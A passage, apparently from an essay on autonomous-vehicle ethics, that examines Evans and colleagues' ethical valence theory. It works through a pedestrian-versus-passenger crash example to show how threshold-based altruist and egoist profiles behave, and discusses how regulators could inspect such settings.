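They typically count a risk as severe when the chance of serious injury reaches 10 per cent. They put this threshold at an impact speed of 25 km/h for a pedestrian and a change in speed of 28 km/h for a frontal crash between vehicles.

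Suppose the pedestrian in the ten-metre example has a higher valence than the passenger. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h, which is above the threshold. If it swerves, the passenger's risk is also above the threshold, at 0.20 for the wall and 0.14 for the oncoming car. If each profile switches sides once its limit is passed, it ends up protecting the person it was meant to put second. The altruist brakes in lane and hits the pedestrian, because swerving would put the passenger at severe risk. The egoist swerves and saves the pedestrian, because braking would put the pedestrian at severe risk.

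A designer could avoid this by adding a rule for cases in which everyone's risk is severe, but the order matters most in those cases. The threshold is also arbitrary. If the passenger's risk at the wall were 0.09 instead of 0.20, the altruist would swerve.

Evans and colleagues do not let the car add up different people's claims, so a large group counts for no more than its worst-placed member. This prevents a group from outweighing an individual by numbers alone, but it has the same drawback as Leben's rule in the minibus case. They also recognise that Germany's ban on using personal features would leave only broad categories, such as cyclist and pedestrian, for setting valences.

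Ethical valence theory is still useful because it makes the choices visible. A regulator could read the profile, the valences and the threshold separately, and ban or require particular settings, whereas in a weighted sum a preference for passengers can be hard to find among dozens of other numbers. Germany's Mercedes rule, for example, would probably rule out the threshold egoist, which puts the passenger first whenever the risk to other people is less than severe. Evans and colleagues do not say which profile is right, and they regard choosing the profile and valences as a way for people to keep control over the machine.
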